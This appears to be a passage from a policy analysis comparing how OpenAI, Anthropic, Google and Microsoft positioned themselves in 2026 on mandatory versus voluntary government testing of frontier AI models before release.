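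The proposal also has the same gap as OpenAI's first comment to NTIA. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the proposal's rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI left undefined. The institute also objects that CAISI would develop the missing tests with the companies it was supposed to measure.

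In Washington that month, Altman urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval before a release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026). He wanted more money for the Commerce Department's testing, and more scientists who understand cybersecurity and biological weapons. President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The Next Web describes Altman's visit as an attempt to keep that process voluntary, an aim that is hard to reconcile with the blueprint. OpenAI's position makes more sense if it would accept mandatory testing but not a requirement that models pass.

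In the meantime, OpenAI gave the government early access to Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for cyber risk. Altman told Axios in September that the review was voluntary, "But we of course did it."

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a very different policy. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, it called for a testing system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. This proposal was far stricter than Anthropic's 2025 filing. Anthropic's October draft bill was narrower.

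Google and Microsoft both agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test their models, but neither is known to have said that year whether testing should be compulsory. Microsoft said in ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* (2026) that such tests need national security expertise that only bodies like CAISI and the agencies they work with have. It had told NIST much the same in 2024. Its view of who should test models has therefore changed very little, but it hasn't repeated its support for making a license depend on the result.

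A change of president can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic asked for more in 2026 than in 2025. The administration had become more interested in testing, but only voluntary testing, and both companies asked for more than that. Growing concern about the models is a more likely reason. In its blueprint, OpenAI reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems, meaning AI was starting to help build better AI.

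The two companies still disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a model's release. Their audience doesn't explain this well, since both deal with the same officials. Neither does a wish to burden rivals, since critics accuse both of supporting rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. More likely, they differ in how dangerous they expect the next models to be, or in how much delay they would accept to make those models safer.
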